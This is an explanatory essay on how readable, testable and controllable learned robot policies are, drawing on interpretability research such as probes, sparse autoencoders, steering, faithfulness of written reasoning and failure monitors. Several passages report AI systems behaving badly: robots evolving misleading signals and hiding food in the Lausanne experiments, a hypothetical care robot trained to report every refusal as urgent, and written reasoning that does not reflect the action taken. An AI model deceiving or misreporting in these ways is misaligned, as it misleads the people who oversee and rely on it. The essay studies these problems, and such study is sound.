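OpenVLA, the robot model that failed when objects moved, has about 7 billion weights. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 222 years.

A team of 222 people could read all the weights in one year, but none of them could report what her share did, because the effect of any weight depends on the others. In the small network, nobody could tell what h₂ was for without knowing that the last step subtracts it. By contrast, if the team divided up an enormous legal code, each reader could report what her part required, and they could combine their reports to understand the whole.

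A long document is also readable if people can summarise it. Rudin cites a finding from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. They understand a hospital, which has far more parts, by grouping the parts into wards and departments. A network's weights might also fall into meaningful groups, but ordinary training does not require them to.

### Decision trees against neural networks

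Some writers would therefore use decision trees, a different kind of learning program, for decisions about people. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the program reaches a verdict. A computer can learn the questions from data, and people can read them afterwards.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) makes the best-known case for decision trees in machine ethics, using the example of an imaginary bank whose learning program recommends mortgages. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program never receives an applicant's race. However, approvals of black applicants have been falling. When someone submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

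Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it made a decision. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may find a test for whether the applicant was born in or used to live in a poor area. Location also stood in for group membership in the home-care records, and an auditor who saw the word "district" in a tree would at least know what to investigate.

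Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want programs to be predictable to the people they affect. They compare this with *stare decisis*, the principle that judges should follow earlier decisions where they can, which lets people sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them. Similarly, a patient might want to know that the robot will leave him alone if he refuses a vitamin while clear-headed, whether he refuses today or next month.

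The argument for decision trees rests on transparency, but predictability is a separate requirement that a tree does not automatically meet. If the company retrained the tree every week, its questions might change each time, and patients could not rely on last week's version. A neural network with fixed weights may be more consistent, but patients could learn what to expect from it only by experience. A published tree that rarely changes would be both transparent and predictable.

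On the other side of this debate, Santos-Lang's *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* compares ways of making decisions to blood types. A population with many blood types can survive more kinds of plague, and a society that includes rule-followers, experimenters and people guided by close relationships may solve more kinds of problem. He therefore warns against mass-producing software modelled on a single individual. He has also defended neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs through random changes and selection, arguing that the norms of any age must be free to change. In his view, people are harder to hack than machines partly because they do not conform perfectly to such norms.

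Changing norms are a good reason not to fix a robot's rules for ever, but they are also a reason to prefer readable rules to networks. Judges can overturn a precedent because they know what it is. If a hospital decided that patients with mild dementia should have more say, its staff could find and rewrite the relevant question in a decision tree. If they retrained a network, they could not see what else had changed.

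The argument about hackers holds only if the robots differ from one another, and using networks does not guarantee that. If 5,000 home-care robots run the same network, a trick that works on one works on all of them, so 5,000 different decision trees would be safer. Still, publishing a rule does help people who want to exploit it. Rudin replies that a well-designed rule is hard to exploit, because the way to raise a well-designed credit score is to become more creditworthy. That works for credit but less well for medicine, where a patient who learns that the robot leaves whenever he mentions nausea can mention it to make the robot leave.

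### Explanations added afterwards

Engineers might keep the network and add an explanation, commonly by training a simpler model to imitate it and then reading that model instead. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is dangerous where the stakes are high. Unless the simple model matches the network in every case, which would make the network unnecessary, it is wrong in some cases, and people do not know which. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is for a decision the network did not make.

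An explanation could match the robot's decisions in every available case and still be wrong. In the earlier home-care example, every confused patient was in bed and every lucid one was up. A simple model based on whether the patient was confused could match all the robot's decisions in those records, even if the robot only detected whether the patient was in bed. Nurses who trusted this explanation would believe the robot was responding to confusion and would miss the fault.

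Rudin sees a mistake of this kind in ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The news organisation built a simple model of the program's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to Rudin, the program may have used only age, criminal history and other facts that are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model did not describe how COMPAS worked, although the program's results could still be unfair.

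Another method marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Rudin shows two such maps for a picture of a Siberian husky, one with the evidence for "husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image influenced the network, but not how the network used them. If the home-care robot's map highlighted the patient's face, the robot might be responding to drowsiness, age or skin colour.

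Explanations added afterwards can still expose a crude mistake. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in images from one type of machine, and she thinks even such an explanation would have revealed this. The mistake is easy to see when a map highlights printed letters, but a map that highlights a face shows little about how the network reached its decision.

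### How far can readable models go?

Rudin proposes instead making the model readable from the start. One of her example models uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those facts, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

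A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the rule list f with the smallest value of

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

The number λ is the smallest reduction in the error rate that justifies an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, which means correcting at least ten of the 1,000 home-care records. A rule that would get help to eight patients who speak little of the local language would not qualify, so keeping the list short can harm small groups. However, people can see how short the list is and can lower λ or add the missing rule themselves.

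Many researchers expect readable models to be less accurate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes the view that rule systems and decision trees usually predict less well than neural networks. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Readable models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did.

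She suggests that the law could ban unreadable models for some high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, describes a version in which whoever wants to use the unreadable model bears the burden of proof, and predicts that such models would then rarely, if ever, qualify.

Rudin's claim is most convincing for data like the twenty yes-or-no facts about a home visit, and less convincing for camera images. She argues that designers can make image models somewhat readable too, but nobody appears to have published a short list of rules that moves a robot arm as well as a large network does. The home-care company could use a readable rule to decide on refusals and a network for everything else. But if the rule depends on whether the patient is confused, and the network determines that from a camera image, that part of the decision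 is still largely opaque.

Trees can also become unreadable. Rudin notes that common methods for learning them may produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. With twenty facts, a tree could have over a million endings, too many for anyone to read. But a patient's family could still read how it reached a particular decision, which they could not do with a network, because each decision follows a single path of at most twenty questions. This works only if the questions are about meaningful facts, such as "address" or "drug". A tree that tested whether pixel 4,017 was darker than pixel 212 would be no clearer than a network.

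### Nurses are hard to read too

Nobody can read a nurse's brain, and the reasons people give for their choices are often wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it. Similarly, a nurse who accepts a patient's refusal at the end of a long shift may sincerely cite the patient's wishes when the real cause is fatigue. Santos-Lang argues in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011) that pessimism about the morality of learning machines is no more justified than pessimism about our own children.

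This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a complete causal account of a robot's decisions, since no human could give one for their own. In some ways a robot is easier to study than a person, because its makers can record every number inside it or repeat a decision with one fact changed.

But a nurse's reasons are useful even when they poorly describe what went on in her head. If she says she left because the drug could wait, a colleague can check whether it could, and can hold her to the same standard next week. If the colleague shows her that it could not wait, she can usually apply the correction to other drugs and patients at once. A policy that outputs only movements comes with no stated reasons that people can check, and its makers cannot correct it by telling it what it got wrong. Some newer robot models write out their reasoning before they move, but people could rely on that reasoning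 in the same way only after establishing that it governs the movement.

### Is it enough to test the robot?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to rely on treatments that are well tested but poorly understood, and that accuracy may likewise matter more than explanation when doctors use a learning program. By the same reasoning, a robot that handled thousands of refusals well would deserve some trust, even if nobody could interpret its weights.

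Tests can provide a good deal of evidence. If the robot handles 3,000 randomly chosen refusals without a mistake, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it errs less than once in a thousand. If its only inputs are the twenty facts, they can test all 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer could run the policy on them within minutes. Nurses would have to decide the right answers, which at one a minute would take about nine years of full-time work. This is expensive but possible for a large company.

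A robot with a camera cannot be tested on every possible image. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible forms. The 95 per cent confidence also applies only while new refusals resemble those in the test. To judge whether they do, people need some idea of what the robot responds to. A team that doesn't know the robot relies on the bed has no particular reason to test it on a confused patient in an armchair. Drug trials face a similar problem, since a medicine may act differently in patients unlike those in the trial. But the medicine stays the same after the trial, whereas each retraining gives the robot a policy that nobody has tested.

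Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves but had good reason to trust that they would lead towards a win. The programmers knew what the program was searching for because they had written that part. The makers of a robot with a learned policy know only what they rewarded, and the trained system may pursue something else, as the character that ran past its coin did.

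### What the patient loses

Suppose the robot accepts a refusal and the patient ends up in hospital. His daughter asks why it left. The company can give her the camera images, the weights and the resulting movement, but none of these is a reason. She cannot tell whether the robot misheard her father, overlooked his confusion or gave too much weight to his wish to be alone, and each would call for a different complaint. A patient who gets a nurse he did not want faces the same problem, and he has some claim to know on what grounds his decision was overridden.

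European law recognises part of that claim. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under these rules had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in terms the customer could understand, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company will find this hard if its engineers cannot say what principles a network applies.

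A partial remedy is to tell people what would have changed the outcome, for instance that the robot would have called a nurse if the patient had missed one more dose. This helps the daughter if the dose count was wrong, but not much if she knows something the robot could not record, such as that her father's wife had died the day before. Rudin notes a similar problem with COMPAS, which does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out.

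Opacity also delays the discovery of bias. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, the bank's critics had statistics only because the program had already turned people down. An auditor of the home-care robot could look for unequal treatment in advance, but she would have to guess where to look. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the twenty facts, and any combination might pick out a group that the robot treats badly. If she tested each one at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 57 would look suspicious by chance. If the robot followed a short list of rules, she could start with the facts used in them.

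## How much can researchers now see inside a robot's learned policy?

Since 2025, several research groups have examined vision-language-action models with tools developed for language models. They have found recognisable quantities inside these networks, such as the gripper's distance from its target, and have changed a robot's movements by altering them. This does not yet let them read the rules a robot follows. The home-care robot's network could contain the information that a patient is confused without using it to decide anything. It could also use the information in a way nobody can state, because the effect depends on many other facts.

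### More quantities than numbers

When a policy processes an image, each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. A network usually represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, or coordinates. In superposition, the network spreads each quantity over several coordinates, so each coordinate carries parts of many quantities and is hard to interpret on its own.

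Suppose one layer of the home-care robot's network has two coordinates and represents three facts. If several facts hold at once, their contributions add together.

| Fact | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is confused | 1 | 0 |
| Patient is in bed | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Drug is for the heart | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A first coordinate of −0.5 could mean that the patient is in bed or that the drug is for the heart, and only the second coordinate shows which. If all three facts hold, their contributions cancel out, and the activity is the same as if none did. Such collisions do little harm to a network's performance if the facts rarely occur together in training. But here the robot would overlook a confused man in bed who refuses his heart drug.

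### Finding information with a probe

A linear probe tests whether a layer contains information about a fact. Researchers record the layer's activity in many situations and note whether the fact holds in each. They then look for a weighted sum of the coordinates that is high when the fact holds and low otherwise. In the example, the first coordinate alone is a fairly good probe for confusion. It exceeds 0.25 for no lucid patient and for every confused patient except the one for whom all three facts hold.

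Probes work well on robot models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which probes read objects' positions and the robot's actions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90 per cent accuracy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes to identify the type of instruction a model had received, such as normal, blank or negated. The probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time in all five models that take instructions.

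However, when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 97 per cent of 30 attempts, compared with 87 per cent when they told it to. Instructions did matter in tests where one scene allowed ten different tasks, and leaving the instruction blank cut the model's success from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent. The model apparently used the name of the task but not the words "do not". A hospital that relied on the probe alone would learn that the prohibition had reached the network and might wrongly expect the robot to obey it.

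### Splitting activity into features

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe how the usual version works. An encoder turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of feature strengths α₁, α₂ and so on, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activity. It has one fixed direction uᵢ for each feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, and adds the results to a constant b, which gives x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

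‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises the features' total strength, which makes the autoencoder use few of them. If λ is 0.2 and one feature could rebuild a quantity of strength a, the total is lowest when the feature has a strength of a − 0.1, or zero if a is below 0.1, so weak quantities disappear from the description.

In the home-care example, an autoencoder could recover the three directions in the table and describe a confused patient in bed as "confused" plus "in bed". But suppose, as in an earlier example, that every confused patient in the records was in bed and every lucid one was up. The activity for a confused patient in bed is (0.5, 0.87). A single feature pointing in that direction rebuilds it with a strength of 1, while two separate features need a total strength of 2. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder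 towards one feature for "confused and in bed", and researchers who found it could not tell which of the two facts the robot responds to. Grant and colleagues point out that features likewise cannot separate objects from the places where they stood in training.

Researchers usually name each feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and could interpret 95 of them. The features they describe in detail include one that is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp and one that is active while the robot carries something.

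An autoencoder can capture nearly all of a layer's activity and still lose information needed to control the robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of a middle layer of OpenVLA with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 99.9 per cent of the variation, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. The robot's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors then compound. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts after the same replacement.

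### Steering a robot through its features

A feature that is active before every grasp may play no part in causing it. Researchers test this by steering: they hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect from the feature's name.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) were the first to steer vision-language-action models like this, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used single neurons instead of an autoencoder. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running result, and they checked which words in the model's vocabulary that list favoured. After robot training, fewer than a quarter of the neurons had switched to favouring movements, and many of the others still favoured words with a common theme. In simulation, the researchers forced groups of "fast" or "slow"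 neurons to be active. OpenVLA's arm moved on average 28 per cent further with the "fast" groups, although the effect was negligible in some settings.

Features from sparse autoencoders produced more specific changes. When Swann and colleagues forced the feature for a gripper above its target, π0.5's simulated arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Forcing the feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

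An autoencoder may have thousands of features, so someone must choose which ones to steer. Jin and colleagues use the robot's movement to choose them. Their program finds the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the gripper's path. It groups these points into events, such as a grasp or a release, and selects features whose activity changes at those events. In OpenVLA, suppressing these features affected success more than suppressing features chosen by other criteria. In π0.5, changing single features in the part that processes images and words had almost no effect, while changing those in the part that produces movements usually made the robot fail. The method misses any event that doesn't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping. It would also miss a patient's refusal unless the robot moved differently in response.

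*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method intended to give finer steering by letting one feature hold several numbers, such as a position in space. In one test, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the researchers changed features inside a model called MolmoAct2 to redirect its predicted reach from the requested object to the other. They measured this effect against the redirection produced by copying in the layer's activity from a run with the other object. At a late layer, one three-number feature achieved 99.7 per cent of that redirection, compared with 98.2 per cent for one ordinary feature. At an earlier layer that dealt with the image, ordinary features achieved 97.3 per cent and the new ones 84.6 per cent. The new features therefore gave little or no extra control in this test.

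The same paper also traces behaviour back to training data, which may be more useful to a robot's makers. The researchers divided the data into small pieces and linked a feature for recovering from failed attempts to fewer than 1.4 per cent of them. Leaving those pieces out of training removed the behaviour. The home-care company could search for the records behind a bad habit in this way, if it had first found a feature for the habit.

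Steering can also do the opposite of what a feature's name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues steered OpenVLA with features for 14 kinds of movement. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π0.5, however, forcing a feature that normally accompanied movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed's team attributes this to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions and considers the feature correctly named. Even so, an engineer who strengthened a "careful" feature without testing it could make a robot less careful.

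### Memorised scenes or general skills?

If most features were tied to particular training scenes, that would help explain why robots fail when objects move. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it is tied to one episode or scene. For each of two datasets, they labelled 30 features by hand and used them to train a simple classifier, which then labelled the rest. The classifier's inputs were how often, how long and how strongly each feature was active, and in what share of episodes.

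| Model and training data | Features classed as memorised |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one group of LIBERO tasks | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO (130 tasks) | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 89.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high figures result from the method Swann's team used. Swann's team averaged the activity over a whole camera frame before fitting the autoencoder, which mixes information about the image, the instruction and the coming movement. Ahmed's team fitted its autoencoder to each part separately and kept a feature's name only if it still applied in episodes that were not used to choose it. Many names met this test, and in OpenVLA some also applied on a task that the method had never used.

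Averaging can clearly destroy information. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 positions that hold its upcoming movements, and rebuilt the activity from the resulting features, the model's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. But the features that Ahmed's team could name show only that general features exist, and the unnamed ones could still be mostly memorised. Swann's classifier may also count a feature as memorised because what it represents is rare. If four of the 1,000 home-care records show a patient choking, a feature for choking would be active in very few episodes, even if it worked well on new patients.

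Swann's team recommends comparing the shares between models rather than relying on the absolute figures. The comparison suggests that more varied training data produce more general features, which fits the gains from varied data on LIBERO. Researchers still dispute how much any one model has memorised.

### From a feature to a rule

Probes have shown that robot models contain a lot of information, and steering has shown that the models use some of it. None of these studies identifies the complete rule a policy follows, and steering one feature at a time would not reveal it.

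Suppose researchers find one feature for a critical dose and another for two missed doses, and forcing either makes the home-care robot call a nurse. This shows that the policy uses both facts, but the robot may call if either condition holds or, like the faulty version of the small network described earlier, only if exactly one does. To find out, the researchers would have to force both features together. Each additional feature adds only one single-feature test but doubles the number of possible combinations.

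A steering test that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They think several features carry the same information, so a policy may depend on a fact even if switching off any one feature for it has no effect.

Their main experiment replaced much more than one feature. They recorded the activity of π0.5's last movement-producing layers during one task, then inserted the recording while the robot did another. In simulation, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. They also tried this on a real arm after moving the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed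 its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies run movements tied to fixed coordinates and that this explains why they fail when objects move, but the experiment does not quite show this. Layers close to the output have to specify where the arm should go, so inserting a recording of their activity would probably reproduce the old movement even in a policy that represented the scene perfectly. Without the recording, the same arm went to the object's new position.

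The same researchers could also restore the correct goal without any instruction in four of the five models that take instructions, by editing the part that processes images and words. In models with a separate part for producing movements, that part holds the coordinates. Researchers can therefore say roughly where such a model represents its goal, but not how it would choose between goals in a new situation.

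### Can internal features explain a failure?

Understanding part of a policy may be enough to warn people that something is going wrong. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that tracks named features and raises an alarm when their activity differs from the pattern seen in successful attempts. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts. A monitor that used all of the activity, without picking out named features, caught 95 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful attempts.

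The named features are also meant to show what went wrong when a robot fails. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. A program given only the record of features writes a short diagnosis, for example that the feature for closing the gripper was active before the one for being near the bowl. With OpenVLA, these diagnoses identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record. Ahmed's team attributes the poor results to the limited set of named concepts, which did not cover enough stages of each task.

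In a test where a real robot arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. Its diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could check. The daughter who asks why the robot left her father might learn from such a tool when the robot's behaviour became abnormal, but she could not rely on the tool's explanation.

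### Can a robot's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

Some newer models write out their reasoning before each movement, but this text may not explain why the robot moved as it did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The reasoning model built by Tang and colleagues lost most of its success when it reasoned less, which shows that reasoning helped it but not that the text gave the real reasons for its movements.

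Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its actions by changing the text and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movement steps. They used ten LIBERO tasks in which only the instruction determines the goal. When they put the wrong object in the instruction, for example telling the robot to turn on the cream cheese box instead of the stove, the robot reasoned about the wrong object and its success rate fell by about 86 percentage points. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the correct one, the success rate recovered by 47.8 points.

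The text therefore influenced the movements but did not fully determine them. Success was still 38 points lower than with a correct instruction, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction probably still affected the movements directly. Inserting text may also have disturbed the model, but the researchers did not measure how much that alone affected success.

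*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's actions depend on its written reasoning by stopping the reasoning early. If the robot's action after two steps of reasoning is almost the same as its action after all of them, the later steps had little influence. On LIBERO tasks, the action changed comparatively little when the model wrote no reasoning. The paper suggests this is because the model started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

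Foutter and colleagues examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded better driving. An annotator compared the models' reasoning in 200 scenes and judged whether it matched what the camera showed. After training, the planned path often came closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse. The link between good reasoning and good driving was too weak to judge one by the other.

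They then trained a separate network to check whether the scene description, justification, decision and planned path agreed, and used its scores as a reward. This raised the measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent compared with an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and made the model respond 1.6 times as well to edited scenes with rare events. But the paper also shows that agreement is not enough to establish faithfulness. A policy can write a consistent justification and still compute its movement without using the text.

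Even when a robot's written reasoning does guide its actions, the result may not match that reasoning. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. The home-care robot could write that it will leave the tablet within reach, have no other goal, and still put the tablet on the floor.

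To test why a robot called a nurse after a patient's refusal, its makers could change its written reasoning from "the patient is confused" to "the patient is lucid" and keep the camera images the same. If the robot still called a nurse, the sentence about confusion would not have been the reason for the call. If it accepted the refusal, the sentence would have mattered in that case, but the makers would have to repeat the test with many patients before a nurse could rely on the robot's written reasoning.

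### Real robots and moral decisions

Most of the figures above come from simulation, but Häon and colleagues also steered the speed and lifting height of a real arm as it moved toy animals. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, used linear probes to guide small changes to π0.5's activity. Grant and colleagues report that these changes altered the grasp and the choice of object on real hardware. Swann's team has also steered a real robot's choice of object. Grant's own physical tests covered one model and one pair of tasks. Ahmed's team tried its failure monitor on a real arm but steered features only in simulation. Foutter's driving tests used recorded and digitally edited scenes.

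None of these studies examined a moral rule. Their features concern things such as speed, position, grasping and progress through a task. Foutter's study comes closest, because whether a car yields affects people's safety, but it tested whether the model's reasoning was consistent and did not examine what rule the car follows when it yields.

The same tools might still find morally relevant information. Jin and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have revealed abstract and safety-relevant concepts in large language models, and robot models often start from networks trained on similar text. A robot could have a feature that represents a patient's confusion, or even consent. Such a feature would be much harder to check than one for a grasp, because no simulator can label which patients understood what they were refusing. To test whether the robot used the feature, researchers would also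 have to make it treat lucid patients as confused and vice versa, which they could not safely do with patients who need their medicine.

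## In what ways do people lose control of a robot that has learned its rules?

Control over a robot consists of four abilities: to predict what it will do, to correct it, to stop it, and to say who is responsible for what it does. People can have this kind of control over something without understanding how it works. The owner of a guide dog knows roughly what it will do at a kerb, can train it out of a bad habit, can hold it back by its harness, and is responsible if it bites someone. People can also lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A nurse might be able to switch off a home-care robot at any moment, for example, but be unable to predict when she will need to.

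### Predicting how often, and predicting when

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots bring residents water for their pills. It argues that people can use a robot only if they can predict its behaviour, and that even 99 per cent reliability may not be enough in a hospital. At that rate, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day gets 100 of them wrong. To get only one wrong, it would need to be 99.99 per cent reliable.

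A robot's error rate does not show how its mistakes are distributed. Suppose a robot makes 200 visits to residents a day, with 50 movements in each, and gets 1 per cent of its movements wrong. If the 100 mistakes occur at random, about 40 per cent of visits will include at least one. Most of the mistakes will be trivial, and the staff will soon learn to keep an eye on the robot. But if all 100 occur in two visits, the other 198 will go perfectly. The staff will then have good reason to relax, and probably nobody will be watching during the two visits in which every movement is wrong.

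Learned systems can fail where no person would, which makes their mistakes hard to predict. Nurses can often anticipate a colleague's mistakes because people tend to fail at things they find difficult. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, give the example of Watson, an IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, a mistake even a novice would have avoided. A robot that handles complicated refusals well may therefore still get an easy one wrong.

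The best reply is that people often need only an error rate. Vallor and Bekey write that responsible makers would release a learning system only if it failed markedly less often in controlled tests than the average person doing the same task. This rule is sensible for a health service choosing between robots and overworked staff, as long as conditions haven't changed so much that the tests are out of date. It is less useful to a nurse deciding whether to stay in the room with a robot.

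### The Lausanne robots

The best-known case of robots that surprised their makers comes from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where robots evolved to mislead one another. Popular accounts say the robots learned to lie. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square that contained food and poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison.

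Each robot's behaviour depended on a network with 30 weights, which started with random values. For 500 generations, a program selected the best 20 per cent, recombined their weights with small random changes, and used the results for the next generation. The researchers compared groups of identical robots with groups of unrelated ones, and selecting the best individuals with selecting the best groups.

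Useful signals evolved in three of these four combinations, and robots usually lit up near the food or the poison. In the fourth, where unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up far from the food. Other robots still tended to drive towards the light in 17 of the 20 repetitions. These groups collected fewer points than groups whose blue lights the researchers had disabled.

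In a later version of this fourth combination, robots evolved to hide the food from one another. Mitri, Floreano and Keller explain in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009) that only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that lit up there attracted rivals. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food.

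The usual reply is that the experimenters set the goal. They awarded the points, limited the space at the food and chose to select individual robots. Misleading signals did not evolve under the other selection rules. A robot with 30 weights also had no intention to deceive, so "deceptive" describes only the effect of its signals.

This is good reason to think the robots did not rebel, but it does not make their behaviour predictable. The researchers rewarded only time at the food and did not ask for misleading signals. Floreano and colleagues were also surprised that the robots kept following a light that misled them. A home-care company could make a similar mistake if ten of its robots shared one nurse and it scored each robot only on its own patients' health. Training could then favour robots that reported every refusal as urgent.

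### When the robot goes on learning

*First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the highly predictable behaviour of robots that follow a fixed program with the less predictable behaviour of robots that revise their algorithm from experience. Many robots that have learned their rules fit neither description, because they stop learning before anyone uses them. A policy with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input unless its makers have built in some randomness, so a hospital could repeat last year's test and get the same result.

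If the robot keeps learning in use, its policy may no longer be the one that was tested. Suppose a robot uses the small policy from earlier, with one weight for confusion, one for heart drugs and a constant, and on delivery calls a nurse for 90 per cent of confused patients who refuse a heart drug. It keeps learning in steps of the same size as before, and whenever a patient is annoyed that a nurse has come, it treats the annoyance as a sign that it should have accepted the refusal. After ten such patients, it calls a nurse in only 50 per cent of these cases, although no engineer has changed the software.

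The makers can avoid this by freezing the policy, collecting records from all their robots, and testing each retrained version before they release it, but the robot then cannot adapt to a patient between releases. Learning in use also exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Vallor and Bekey point out that Tesla's customers chose to try its driving system, while the pedestrians around them did not.

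### Correcting what a robot has learned

People can edit a written rule directly, but they usually have to retrain a learned policy to correct it, which can also change decisions that were already right. If the makers retrain the home-care robot to call a nurse whenever a patient refuses a blood thinner, they can check for side effects by running the old and new policies on the same cases and listing every difference. If the robot's only inputs are the twenty yes-or-no facts about a visit, a computer can compare the two policies on every combination of those facts. The correction has worked if the new policy calls a nurse for every refused blood thinner and no other decision has changed. For a robot with a camera, the makers can compare the policies only on images they have, so they may miss changes on other images.

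Retraining can also make a robot lose abilities. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment (2026)* gives the example of a robot trained to pick up a green mug. The original model could already tell colours apart, so the robot should also be able to pick up a pink mug of the same shape, but only if retraining has preserved that ability. The paper's remedy is to keep an unchanged copy of the original model during training and to train the robot to describe its movements correctly. The paper reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots.

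### Emergent misalignment

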